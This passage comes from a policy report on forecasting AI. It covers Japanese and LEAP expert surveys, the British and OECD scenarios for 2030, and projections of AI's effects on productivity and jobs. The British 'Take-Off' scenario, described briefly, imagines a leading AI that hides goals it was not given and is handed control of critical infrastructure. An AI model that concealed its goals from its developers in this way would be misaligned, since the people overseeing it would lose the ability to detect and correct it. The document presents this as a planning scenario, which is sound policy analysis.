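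This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people. The experts also gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 on the same assumption. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%, halfway between 50% and 75%. That puts the even-odds date at about 2057, seven years after the headline figure. A government that planned around 2050 would be using a date by which the typical expert thinks AGI probably won't have arrived. The same figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039, which is surely high enough to plan for.

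Probabilities also show how unsure each expert is, which a Delphi survey of dates leaves out. In NISTEP's survey each respondent picks one period per topic, so the spread of answers shows only how much experts disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and uncertainty within experts' own forecasts each made up about half of the total variation. If something similar holds in Japan, the published ranges are much too narrow even before the second round narrows them further.

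Probability questions are harder to word, though. The institute's page on the 2026 results describes AGI in two ways. In the main text, the system must beat a professional at the 90th percentile, but in a footnote it must beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could surpass a very good lawyer years before it surpasses the best lawyer alive, so the two descriptions could lead to different forecasts.

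According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised a report after critics objected to how it had presented an earlier question about the panel's own future opinion. A forecaster who is 90% sure that AI progress will be slow may still expect a third of the panel to call it moderate. Reporting that third as a one-in-three chance of moderate progress would misstate her belief. The 2026 question on AGI also depends on the panel's later judgement, but it avoids this problem because forecasters estimate the probability that a majority will agree.

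### Who counts as an expert

Estimates also depend on who is asked. In the 2026 survey, the institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. A government's choice of respondents could therefore shift the estimate by up to nine years.

The experts in these surveys have very different backgrounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, of whom 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. In Japan's 2019 survey, roughly two-thirds of respondents were academics and about 87% worked in research and development, according to the Institute for Future Engineering. People who work in research and development are well placed to give a technical date. They are less qualified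 to judge when a hospital will pay for a system or when its nurses will trust it, yet they supply the social dates as well. To improve the social dates, organisers could put that question to hospital managers, town clerks and insurers.

### Answers that go out of date

NISTEP scheduled the first round of its latest survey for June and July 2024 and the second for August and September. It published the Delphi results in May 2025, according to Kurogi (2025) in *The 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey*, and the general report in March 2026. A delay of 20 months hardly matters for batteries or river defences in a survey that looks thirty years ahead, but it matters for AI, because most of the rise in task length that the British government recorded between March 2024 and February 2026, from minutes to hours, happened during that delay.

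The survey's answer options were also too broad to separate short-term forecasts. The earliest future period that respondents could choose was "2030 or earlier", and the later ones covered five years each. Someone who expected an AI system within months had to give the same answer as someone who expected it in six years. Readers therefore can't use the results to answer Husic's two-year question, or to see the differences of opinion that matter most to anyone drafting an AI law now.

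Running surveys faster only partly prevents their forecasts from becoming outdated. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results at 3.1 hours, already close to the experts' forecast for December.

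The institute surveys its panel every month and can ask the same people a question again to see whether they have changed their minds. It asked twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. Experts raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs more, from 7.50 to 7.89. NISTEP also repeats questions, but it does so within weeks and to bring opinions together, so its second round doesn't test how experts respond to events. Its 2021 follow-up, *Perspectives of Science and Technology in the post COVID-19 era*, comes closer to such a test. NISTEP found that topics with early dates tended to move even earlier, and topics with late dates even later.

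### The case for asking anyway

*Convergence of Expert Opinion in Medium- and Long-Term Foresight* (Yokoo, Koshiba and Ogasawara, 2015) describes the Delphi method as useful for questions where experts' intuition is the only basis for an answer. Defenders of the method don't claim that experts can see thirty years ahead. When only intuition is available, it makes sense to ask many experts instead of one and to keep the loudest from dominating, but this is no reason to believe that the true date lies within the middle half of their estimates.

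In its reviews up to 2010, NISTEP judged that about two-thirds of the topics from past surveys had been fully or partly realised, according to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023). However, a topic can count as realised even if it did not arrive on time.

The stronger defence is that the surveys give governments more than dates. NISTEP also asks what Japan should do first to bring about each development, and respondents choose up to three priorities from a list that includes training, funding, research facilities and changes to the law. If most respondents say that regulation is holding back an AI system for hospitals, the health ministry can act on that even if the predicted year is off by five years. Cuhls (2016) asks whether the Japanese surveys are worth "the huge effort" and attributes much of their value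 to this link to policy. For example, the results fed into Innovation 25, a national strategy.

NISTEP has also tried to compensate for the Delphi method's tendency to miss breakthroughs. Before the latest Delphi survey, it ran a separate exercise to detect early signs of change. Kurogi explains that specialists could name technologies that might transform science or society, even if nobody yet knows whether they are feasible. Three such surveys drew more than 2,300 responses, many of them about AI, including some from people who work in other fields. There is no second round in which respondents see the majority's view and change their answers to match it, so unusual ideas at least stay on the record.

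## British and OECD scenarios for 2030

Surveys like Japan's give a date for each development on a list, while scenarios describe what a country would be like if several developments arrived together, or if one arrived without another. The British Government Office for Science and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, have both described sets of scenarios for 2030.

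### How the British team built its first five scenarios

More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government departments contributed to the first British set of scenarios in 2023. The team worked fast to have the results ready for the AI Safety Summit in Britain that November. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the method in four stages.

Desk research and workshops produced 27 uncertainties. The team grouped these into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the outcome but whose course nobody knows. The five are how capable AI systems are, who owns and can access them, how safe they are, how much people use them, and how far countries cooperate.

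For each of the five, the team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On access, for example, large technology companies control most models at one extreme, while at the other many start-ups and open-source developers run their own. The team admits that a choice between two extremes is unrealistic, but it kept the number of possible scenarios down to

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

The third stage was to cut these 32 combinations to a usable number, partly by morphological analysis, which lists the possible outcomes of several factors and removes inconsistent combinations. Experts compare the outcomes two at a time. Five factors make ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so a full check takes 40 judgements.

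That is more than the 32 scenarios, so the method doesn't save any judgements at this size. It does make each judgement easier, because an expert considers two outcomes at once instead of five. The method saves judgements on larger problems, since ten two-way factors would give 1,024 scenarios but need only 180 pairwise judgements.

Rejecting a pair of outcomes removes every scenario that contains both. If the experts had decided that people would not make heavy use of unsafe AI, they would have removed eight of the 32 scenarios, because the other three factors can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Later rejections usually remove fewer, because some of their scenarios have already been removed. If each rejected pair shares an outcome with the one before, four rejections can reduce the total from 32 to 24, 20, 16 and then 13.

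The British team also ended up with 13 scenarios, so as few as four of its 40 judgements could have eliminated the other 19. The chapter on method doesn't list the pairs that the team rejected. This omission matters because a single mistaken judgement can remove a quarter of the futures under consideration. The invented judgement about unsafe AI, though it sounds reasonable, would have excluded a scenario that the same office published in 2026, in which a country relies heavily on AI that nobody can control.

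Pairwise checks can also miss a scenario that is implausible only because it combines three outcomes. For example, AI models could be very capable and safe, open and safe, or open and very capable. All three together are less plausible, because anyone who can download a powerful model can try to remove its safeguards.

Experts then voted on the 13 scenarios, and the team kept the five that seemed diverse and interesting enough. It wrote a full narrative for each, restoring detail that the two-way choices had left out. Nobody chose the five for being likely, so the share of them with a given feature isn't the probability of that feature. For instance, all five score 3 or lower out of 5 on global cooperation, but this doesn't make low cooperation certain.

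The choice of five scenarios also linked open access to low safety. The two scenarios with open access, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI 'Wild West'", score 1 and 2 on safety, while the three with restricted access score 4 or 5. A department that tested a policy on open-source models against this set would have found openness and danger together, whether or not one causes the other.

### The scenarios of June 2026

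The office rewrote the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology because AI and world politics had changed so much in three years. It kept the basic method but added a sixth critical uncertainty, labour displacement, which had been part of adoption. Separating the two makes sense, because two countries could use AI equally widely but lose very different numbers of jobs.

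The team scored each of six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. Checking every pair of scores across different uncertainties would take 375 judgements. The Government Office for Science published the number of scenarios it eliminated for 2023 but not for the new set, so readers know less about how it arrived at the new five.

The scenarios describe three levels of AI capability in 2030. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It writes nearly all code and can finish work in software or cyber security that would take an experienced person days, but it struggles with open-ended tasks. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects that would take a month or longer. If progress accelerates, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and automated AI research speeds up further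 improvements in AI.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high security score is a good outcome, but a high displacement score is a bad one for workers. The scores are relative to what the team considers plausible by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and an adoption score of 1 means widespread use.

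In Slow Burn, shortages of computing power and specialised data hold back progress after 2028, and a fall in the value of AI companies slows British growth without causing a recession. AI is equally capable in Open Frontier, but free-to-download models nearly match the best commercial ones. Businesses and criminals can both adopt AI cheaply, and criminals' attacks generally outpace defences. In Augmented Growth, AI is much more capable, but people still check most of its work, unemployment stays stable and growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s.

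Take-Off is the most extreme scenario. The leading AI system has picked up goals in training that its developers didn't intend, and it hides them. An arms race between the United States and China leads officials to dismiss the warning signs and give the system control of critical infrastructure. The economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels.

In the table, job displacement is higher in Open Frontier than in Augmented Growth, although the AI is weaker, so the team doesn't treat job losses as a simple result of better AI. The new set also drops the old link between openness and danger, because security is worst in Take-Off, where a few American organisations control the best systems.

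None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption. The team generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it concedes that law, cost or culture could prevent this. A department worried about British firms failing to use excellent foreign systems would have to write its own scenario.

### Inside Transformation Economy

In Transformation Economy, AI is as capable as in Augmented Growth, but its effects on Britain are far worse. From 2029, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks for much less than the cost of employing one. Most firms respond by automating such jobs. Only half of the people they replace find new work, often for lower pay. Entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors, and unemployment reaches recession levels.

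Productivity rises dramatically, but Britain's economy hardly benefits. People without jobs spend less, which cancels out most of the growth the team would otherwise expect from advanced AI. Two American companies hold nearly all the market for the leading systems, so much of the profit goes abroad. The government collects less income tax and pays out more in welfare.

Patients get better diagnoses and personalised care plans, and anyone can get competent help with coding, design or legal documents. But a small group of skilled professionals and asset owners takes most of the gains. There are large protests, and AI becomes the decisive political issue. Managers still approve the main strategic decisions, although they overrule AI less and less often.

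The scenario gets a fairly good security score of 4. AI systems generally do what their operators intend, and safeguards are far harder to bypass. Some danger remains, partly because businesses have built AI into payment systems and other critical infrastructure so quickly that a successful cyber attack can do more damage. Freely available models, which are about 18 months behind the best, also still help attackers.

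Much of this depends on an assumption about spending. Even more workers lose their jobs in Take-Off, but its economy booms because wealthy people buy more luxuries and firms invest heavily. In Transformation Economy, no such boom makes up for the spending lost when workers become unemployed. Economists who accept the same account of AI and the same number of layoffs could still disagree about which scenario would follow.

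Each scenario ends with a brief outlook to 2040, without scores. In Slow Burn, AI's economic legacy could remain as modest as that of computers in the 1990s, or institutions could be unprepared for a new kind of model. In Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. In Transformation Economy, displaced workers eventually find jobs in care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages, and large-scale automation of physical work looks increasingly likely by 2040. In these outlooks, words such as "likely" apply only if the scenario has already happened.

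### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) focuses more narrowly on how capable the most advanced AI systems will be. The OECD published it in February as a working paper, so it doesn't represent the official views of the organisation or its members. The study draws on research available up to October 2025, interviews with nine specialists, and comments from an OECD expert group.

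These scenarios measure progress with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales on which 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems stood at 2 or 3 on every scale. The table gives the scenarios' hypothetical scores for 2030. "Metacognition" here means an AI system's ability to judge and correct its own reasoning.

| Capability | Progress Stalls (same as late 2024) | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
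|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Nine scales can show uneven progress that a single capability score would hide. Each scenario has two variants built with these scales. In "Forgetful AI", for example, creativity and metacognition improve as in the Progress Continues scenario, but memory stays at 3 on its scale, which also holds back social skills and problem solving. Such a system might write an excellent legal brief but fail to learn a firm's procedures, a difference that would matter to a ministry planning for AI in offices.

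The paper gives evidence for and against each scenario. Progress could stall if larger models stop bringing gains and training in step-by-step reasoning fails to help outside mathematics and coding. The paper compares this with the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose greatly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. But developers have kept finding more efficient methods. Between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, and it would be surprising if such improvements suddenly ended.

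Progress could slow because it is becoming so expensive. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about a hundred times more computing power than the last. Investors did not seem discouraged when the authors were writing, since the five highest-spending American companies were on course for $736 billion of capital spending in 2025 and 2026.

The case for the Progress Continues scenario rests largely on estimates that developers can keep increasing the computing power used for training at the present rate until about 2030. They could then train a model with 10,000 times the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-4. One such training run might draw 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with about 20 for all the data centres in the United States at the time of the estimate. This growth may be physically possible, but nobody has attempted a project on that scale, and more computing power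 may not fix weaknesses such as poor learning from experience.

Progress could accelerate if AI does more of the work of improving AI, but the evidence on this was contradictory. Trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company found that developers using coding assistants completed 26% more tasks in the same time. Another trial found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20% in their own areas of expertise, although the developers believed they had worked faster.

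The OECD paper also extrapolates METR's measure of task length, again at a 50% success rate. For software, it starts from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. In Progress Stalls, task length doubles once more, to about 4 hours, which is a third of the length the British team recorded for the month the OECD paper came out. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and task length reaches 2 days by mid-2030. In Progress Continues, it doubles about eight more times and reaches 24 days.

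The projections stop at one month, given as 43,830 minutes, so they must count 24 hours in a day. The 24 days are therefore about 585 hours, or nearly 15 weeks for someone who works 40 hours a week, yet the summary of the scenario describes tasks that would take a person roughly a month. The same annex contains a smaller error. It gives the task length of OpenAI's GPT-5 as 217 minutes, which is probably a mistaken conversion of 2 hours and 17 minutes, since the starting figure is 137 minutes.

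The calculation for Progress Accelerates is the most fragile. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the doubling times form a series:

7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + ... = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months

However many doublings there are, they never take more than 70 months in total, so the formula predicts tasks of infinite length in under six years. If each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, the limit would be 23 months. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and report that the scenario would arrive in 2027 with a 30% speed-up per doubling, and in 2034 with a 3% speed-up.

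### Where the two exercises agree and differ

The three British trajectories closely resemble the OECD's Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The two teams overlapped, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement between independent teams would. The British team thanks Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, as one of its external experts. The OECD team interviewed a member of the AI Security Institute, which helped to produce the British scenarios. One sentence about robots appears almost word for word in both publications.

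Only the OECD scenarios include one in which progress stops. The British team leaves this out because it expects AI to keep improving even in its slowest scenario. That may well be right, but departments that use only the British scenarios will not test what happens if they buy AI services expecting improvements that never come. The OECD variants also allow some abilities to lag far behind others, whereas each of the five British scenarios uses one of three fixed packages of abilities.

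The British scenarios are also more useful to a ministry because they focus on the consequences of AI, which the OECD paper mostly leaves out. A problem-solving score of 4 is of little use to a finance ministry unless it also knows whether firms will use a system with that score to replace staff, whether the profits will be taxable in Britain, and whether voters will accept the result. The British scenarios cover social life less than economics and security.

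Each consequence added to a scenario makes it less certain. Transformation Economy, for example, requires readers to accept a level of AI capability, then a market with two dominant companies, then rapid adoption, heavy job losses and weak consumer spending. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, takes a simpler approach. It places five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development among a few organisations. CFG concedes that it has not defined these axes precisely, but readers can at least see quickly how the scenarios differ.

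### Assuming no new British policy

Neither British set includes new UK government policies. If Transformation Economy already contained a large retraining programme, for example, officials couldn't use it to judge whether one was worthwhile. In 2023 the team also left out any largely favourable future, since most of the experts it consulted thought that a good outcome would need government action. It acknowledged that the government is implausibly passive in scenarios where it does nothing before 2030.

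This assumption does little harm to the capability scores, because Britain has little influence on how fast American and Chinese companies improve their models. It matters much more for adoption and jobs, which depend on British taxes, employment law, hospitals and schools. Ministers who faced sudden mass unemployment in 2029 would be unlikely to wait until 2030 to respond. Transformation Economy is therefore best read as an estimate of the problem they would have to solve, and is a poor guide to what Britain would be like.

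The team doesn't follow its own rule consistently. In Augmented Growth, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed on international safety standards. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so its government has presumably agreed to them too. The scenario also features transformed public services, which in Britain would require decisions by ministers and public bodies. The most favourable of the five futures therefore contains some of the government action that the rule should exclude. When officials compare it with a bleaker scenario, part of the difference may come from policy rather than from technology or luck.

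### Planning without probabilities

Like the British team, the OECD authors decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios because they consider the uncertainty too great. But a minister who can prepare thoroughly for only two of five scenarios needs some reason to choose those two, and officials will use their own estimates if nobody supplies any.

When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios, it kept only the three with more advanced AI, in effect giving the other two a weight of zero. The British team also forecasts that a few companies will continue to dominate, which implies that Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete, is less likely than the other scenarios. It would be more helpful to state such weights directly.

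*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reply to the objection. It argues that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They ask whether an event is plausible, would have serious consequences and would demand preparation. The paper is a RAND review of forecasts of AGI, which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and the RAND researchers directed, checked and revised it.

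The RAND researchers also doubt that precise odds would be very useful. Because AGI has not arrived, nobody can check a forecaster's record on it. A minister given a forecast of a 20% chance still wouldn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance. The researchers recommend starting with measures that help in many futures, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Governments can then agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI that completes several-week software projects without help.

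This works well for cheap measures with broad benefits, but less well for expensive ones that pay off in only one future. Suppose Britain could spend £1 billion on backup systems that keep banks and power stations running without AI, and that this would save £5 billion if AI capability took off and nothing otherwise. On expected savings alone, the money is well spent if the chance of a take-off is above 20%, so ministers don't need to know whether it is 35% or 55%. If the backups cost £3 billion, the break-even chance would be 60%, and ministers would need to know whether the chance was above or below that.

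Sarma and colleagues recognise this limit. They point out that money spent on speculative dangers cannot be spent on present ones, and that fear of a catastrophe can justify almost any level of precaution. A government that refuses to discuss probabilities has no good answer to someone who demands another billion pounds to prepare for the worst case.

Putting a percentage on each of the five British scenarios would not solve the problem. The team says the real future will mix elements of all five, so the probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. Any one detailed scenario is also very unlikely. If each of a scenario's six scores had a one-in-three chance of being right, given that the previous ones were right, the chance of all six being right would be 1 in 729. An official who saw that figure might wrongly conclude that the scenario was not worth preparing for.

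Rough odds would suit the three capability trajectories better than the full scenarios, because the trajectories overlap much less and, with an added category for a stall, would cover most of the range. The OECD interviews show that experts can give at least a rough ranking. The specialists mostly expected performance in line with Progress Slows or Progress Continues, although they all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. If the British team had put the chance of a take-off by 2030 at between one in ten and one in three, ministers could have rejected the £3 billion backup systems and argued about the £1 billion ones.

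## Projecting economic and labour effects

The British scenarios include growth and unemployment as part of a narrative. Economists who project the effects of AI usually calculate them instead, starting with the tasks that make up people's jobs and adding up the effects across the national economy. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and most of the disagreement is about the inputs.

### From tasks to the national economy

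The calculation needs three estimates. Exposure is the share of a job's or an economy's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Adoption is the share of those exposed tasks for which firms actually use AI by a given date. The cost saving is how much cheaper a task becomes once they do. Weighting tasks by their share of GDP gives an approximation:

productivity gain = exposed share of GDP × adoption × average cost saving

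Suppose that exposed tasks account for 40% of a country's GDP and that AI cuts the cost of each one by 30%.

| Adoption | Calculation | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.30 | 0.6% |
| 25% | 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.30 | 3.0% |
| 60% | 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.30 | 7.2% |

These are total gains, so the effect on yearly growth depends on how long adoption takes. If firms reach 60% adoption in ten years, the 7.2% gain adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 0.35 if they take twenty years.

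The time horizon therefore affects the estimate mainly through adoption. An economist asked about two, five and ten years could keep exposure at 40% and the saving on each task at 30%, and change only the adoption rate. But this assumes that AI stops improving, since better models would also raise exposure and the saving on each task.

A rise in output per hour is easy to confuse with the cost saving it produces, which is a smaller percentage. A worker who produces 30% more per hour needs 1/1.3, or 77%, of the old time for each unit, so the saving is 23%. Using 23% in the last row of the table would cut the gain from 7.2% to 5.5%. Specialists sometimes confuse them too. Lennox and Dixon (2026), in *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI*, count 26% as a time saving in coding, but the developers in the trials behind that figure completed 26% more tasks in the same time, which is a saving of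 21% per task.

### Where the formula fails

The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes. Suppose AI made all the exposed tasks in the invented economy 90% cheaper. The formula gives a gain of 0.40 × 0.90, or 36%. But an economy that needs only 64% of its former resources for the same output can produce 1/0.64 times as much, which is 56% more. The 56% figure still assumes that people keep buying everything in the same proportions. If they bought enough extra of the cheaper goods and services to keep the share of spending on them constant, the gain would be about 150%.

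When tasks are combined in fixed proportions, the work that AI can't speed up also limits how much output can rise. Even if the exposed tasks cost nothing, output could rise by at most 67%, because the other 60% of the work would cost as much as before.

The formula also leaves out new tasks, because economists calculate the exposed share from lists of tasks that people already do. This omission is serious over long periods. Most Americans work in jobs that did not exist in 1940, according to research cited in the Australian employment department's *AI and employment in Australia* (DEWR, 2026).

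Faster research is even harder to include, and the formula would not capture its effect on growth even if all three inputs were accurate. Cheaper tasks raise the level of output once, whereas AI that speeds up scientific discovery could raise growth year after year. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make an economy about 10% larger after twenty years than it would otherwise be, and the gap would keep widening.

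### Acemoglu's low estimate

In 2024 the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu applied this kind of calculation to AI. Lennox and Dixon report that he estimated a productivity gain of 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.07% a year. He has also said that AI would heavily affect only 5% of jobs within ten years. If that 5% roughly represents exposure multiplied by adoption, the 0.66% gain implies an average saving of about 13% on the affected work.

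Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same theorem in the same year, read the evidence on tasks more optimistically, and got about 0.68 points a year, ten times as much. Moderate disagreements about the three inputs can produce a gap this large because the formula multiplies them. If each input is a little over twice as large, the result is ten times as large.

Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies and estimated that it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth. Such comparisons include the effects of new tasks and products, which adding up gains on existing tasks can miss. But the estimate depends on which earlier technology researchers choose. Acemoglu's caution about the evidence on tasks is still partly justified, because researchers tend to run experiments where they expect AI to help.

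Later estimates have mostly been higher than his. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), an OECD paper that started with the United States, estimated that over ten years the gain would be 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) and 0.4 to 0.9 points in labour productivity (output per unit of labour). The labour productivity range is higher because a more productive economy attracts investment, which gives each worker more equipment. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), a review that draws on OECD work, gives 0.3 to 0.7 points for total factor productivity in the United States.

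Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) found that published estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth over ten years range from 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points a year, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026). After ten years, productivity would be 1% higher under the lowest estimate and about 40% higher under the highest. Separate ECB research puts the average gain for the euro area at about 0.35 percentage points a year, near the lower end of that range.

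### The OECD's estimates for the G7

The OECD's most detailed projection, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), adapts Acemoglu's method to individual sectors to project productivity gains over the ten years to 2034.

The economists use a gain of 30% for each task, the average of the three most precise results from published experiments. Results across the experiments range from about 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. The economists measure exposure using ratings of whether AI could make each task significantly faster. By this measure, between 50% and 80% of tasks are exposed in finance, software and other knowledge-intensive services, compared with 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.

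They count a firm as adopting AI only if it uses AI regularly in its core business, so an employee occasionally drafting an email with it is not enough. They assume that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few firms remain. The slow scenario is based on the spread of electricity, the medium one on computers and the internet, and the fast one on mobile phones. Projected adoption in 2034 ranges from 30% to about 60% in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and from 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

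AI is projected to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in Britain and the United States, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, which have fewer of the most exposed services. Labour productivity in the G7 grew by an average of 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026). In the fast scenario, AI alone would therefore raise Britain's productivity about twice as fast as all sources together raised the G7's in that decade.

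A reader can roughly reproduce the top of the British range. If half of British GDP is exposed, adoption is 60% and the saving is 30%, the formula gives a total factor productivity gain of 9% over ten years, or nearly 0.9 points a year. The 2024 paper's figures for labour productivity were about one and a half times those for total factor productivity, and the same ratio here gives labour productivity growth of 1.3 points a year.

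The British figures rest on weaker evidence than the American ones. Britain had no sufficiently comparable survey of adoption, so Filippucci and colleagues estimated current use from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. The British figure of 1.3 therefore depends on an estimate of current use as well as a projection for 2034.

All three scenarios assume large language models no better than those of 2023, but the medium and fast ones add software built on them. The step from slow to medium therefore combines wider adoption with better AI. More importantly, because the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown quickly since 2023, the exposure figures are probably too low for 2034, although nobody knows whether adoption will keep up.

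### What a whole-economy model adds

Adding up savings doesn't show which industries will grow or where displaced workers will go, which ministers also want to know. A general equilibrium model estimates both by letting prices and wages adjust until supply equals demand in every market at once. When the model uses a country's real data on industries, jobs and trade, it is called a computable general equilibrium model.

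If AI lowers the cost of bookkeeping, for example, bookkeepers' fees fall and clients buy somewhat more of it. Unless they buy a great deal more, the industry needs fewer bookkeepers, and some look for other work. The clients also have money left over, which they may spend on restaurant meals or a new kitchen. Restaurants and builders then need more staff, whose wages may rise even if AI doesn't help them with their work. The formula would include only the initial saving on bookkeeping.

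Jobs and Skills Australia, the government's adviser on the labour market, used a model of this kind to look ahead to 2050. Its report, *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), first gives every task two scores between 0 and 1, one for automation, where AI does the task alone, and one for augmentation, where a person does it with AI's help. An occupation's scores are the averages for its tasks. About 4% of Australian workers are in occupations with a high automation score, and 79% are in occupations with a low one. Nearly half of all workers are in occupations with a low automation score and a medium augmentation score.

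The agency then ran three adoption scenarios with Victoria University. In the first, Australia reaches half of AI's full potential use after eight years. In the second, sectors such as public services take twelve years to reach that point, while the rest of the economy takes eight. In the third, augmentation reaches half its potential in five years and automation in ten. Employment keeps growing in all three scenarios, but for some years it grows more slowly than in the agency's ordinary projections. Growth then speeds up, and by 2050 employment is higher than in those projections.

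The results for individual jobs are more informative than the totals. Compared with the ordinary projections, the largest losses are among general clerks, receptionists, bookkeepers, sales and marketing professionals, and a group that includes programmers. The largest gains are among cleaners, nurses and midwives, business managers, construction and mining labourers, and hospitality workers. Several of the jobs that gain have little direct exposure to AI, as in the bookkeeping example.

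Jobs and Skills Australia acknowledges that these scenarios are illustrations and that the adoption dates are assumptions. The model treats all saved time as displaced labour, which is too pessimistic for a hospital where nurses would use the time to see more patients. It also omits new occupations and redesigned jobs, which could change the results in either direction for a particular worker. The agency concludes that Australia should have enough time to prepare "regardless of the actual speed of transition", but the time available in the model depends on the assumed dates. If firms got halfway through adoption in three years instead of eight, the most disruptive period would arrive before many retraining programmes had produced graduates.

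Lennox and Dixon, who work at the Victoria University centre that helped with the agency's model, published a more detailed one in May 2026. It covers 45 industries and 97 occupations. For each task, firms choose the cheapest of three methods: a person working alone, a person using AI, or AI and equipment without a person. In their main case, firms end up augmenting 46.7% of the tasks people do today and automating 9.1%. Australia's GDP is 29.8% higher in the long run, which the economists take to mean roughly two decades.

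Only about a third of that gain, or 10% of GDP, comes directly from doing tasks more productively. The rest comes from extra investment and from labour and capital moving to better uses, which a simple sum over tasks would leave out. GDP rises by 29.8%, but household consumption rises by only 16.2%, because the economy has to devote more of its output to the equipment that automated tasks need. A treasury that quoted only the GDP figure would make the benefit to households look nearly twice as large.

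The result is sensitive to the assumption about how unevenly AI's benefits are spread across tasks. If a few tasks gain far more than the rest, GDP rises by roughly twice as much as it does if most tasks gain about the same amount. Lennox and Dixon also leave out new tasks and faster innovation, so their model corrects only some of the formula's flaws.

| Projection | Method | Horizon | Main assumptions | Result |
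|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Adding up tasks | 10 years from 2024 | AI heavily affects about 5% of jobs | 0.66% productivity gain in total |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Adding up tasks by sector | To 2034 | 30% gain per task; 30% to 60% adoption in Britain and the US | 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity a year in Britain and the US |
| Jobs and Skills Australia | General equilibrium | To 2050 | Half of potential use after 5 to 12 years | Slower job growth at first, higher employment by 2050 |
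| Lennox and Dixon | General equilibrium | About two decades | Firms choose the cheapest method for each task | Australian GDP 29.8% higher, or about 1.3% a year |

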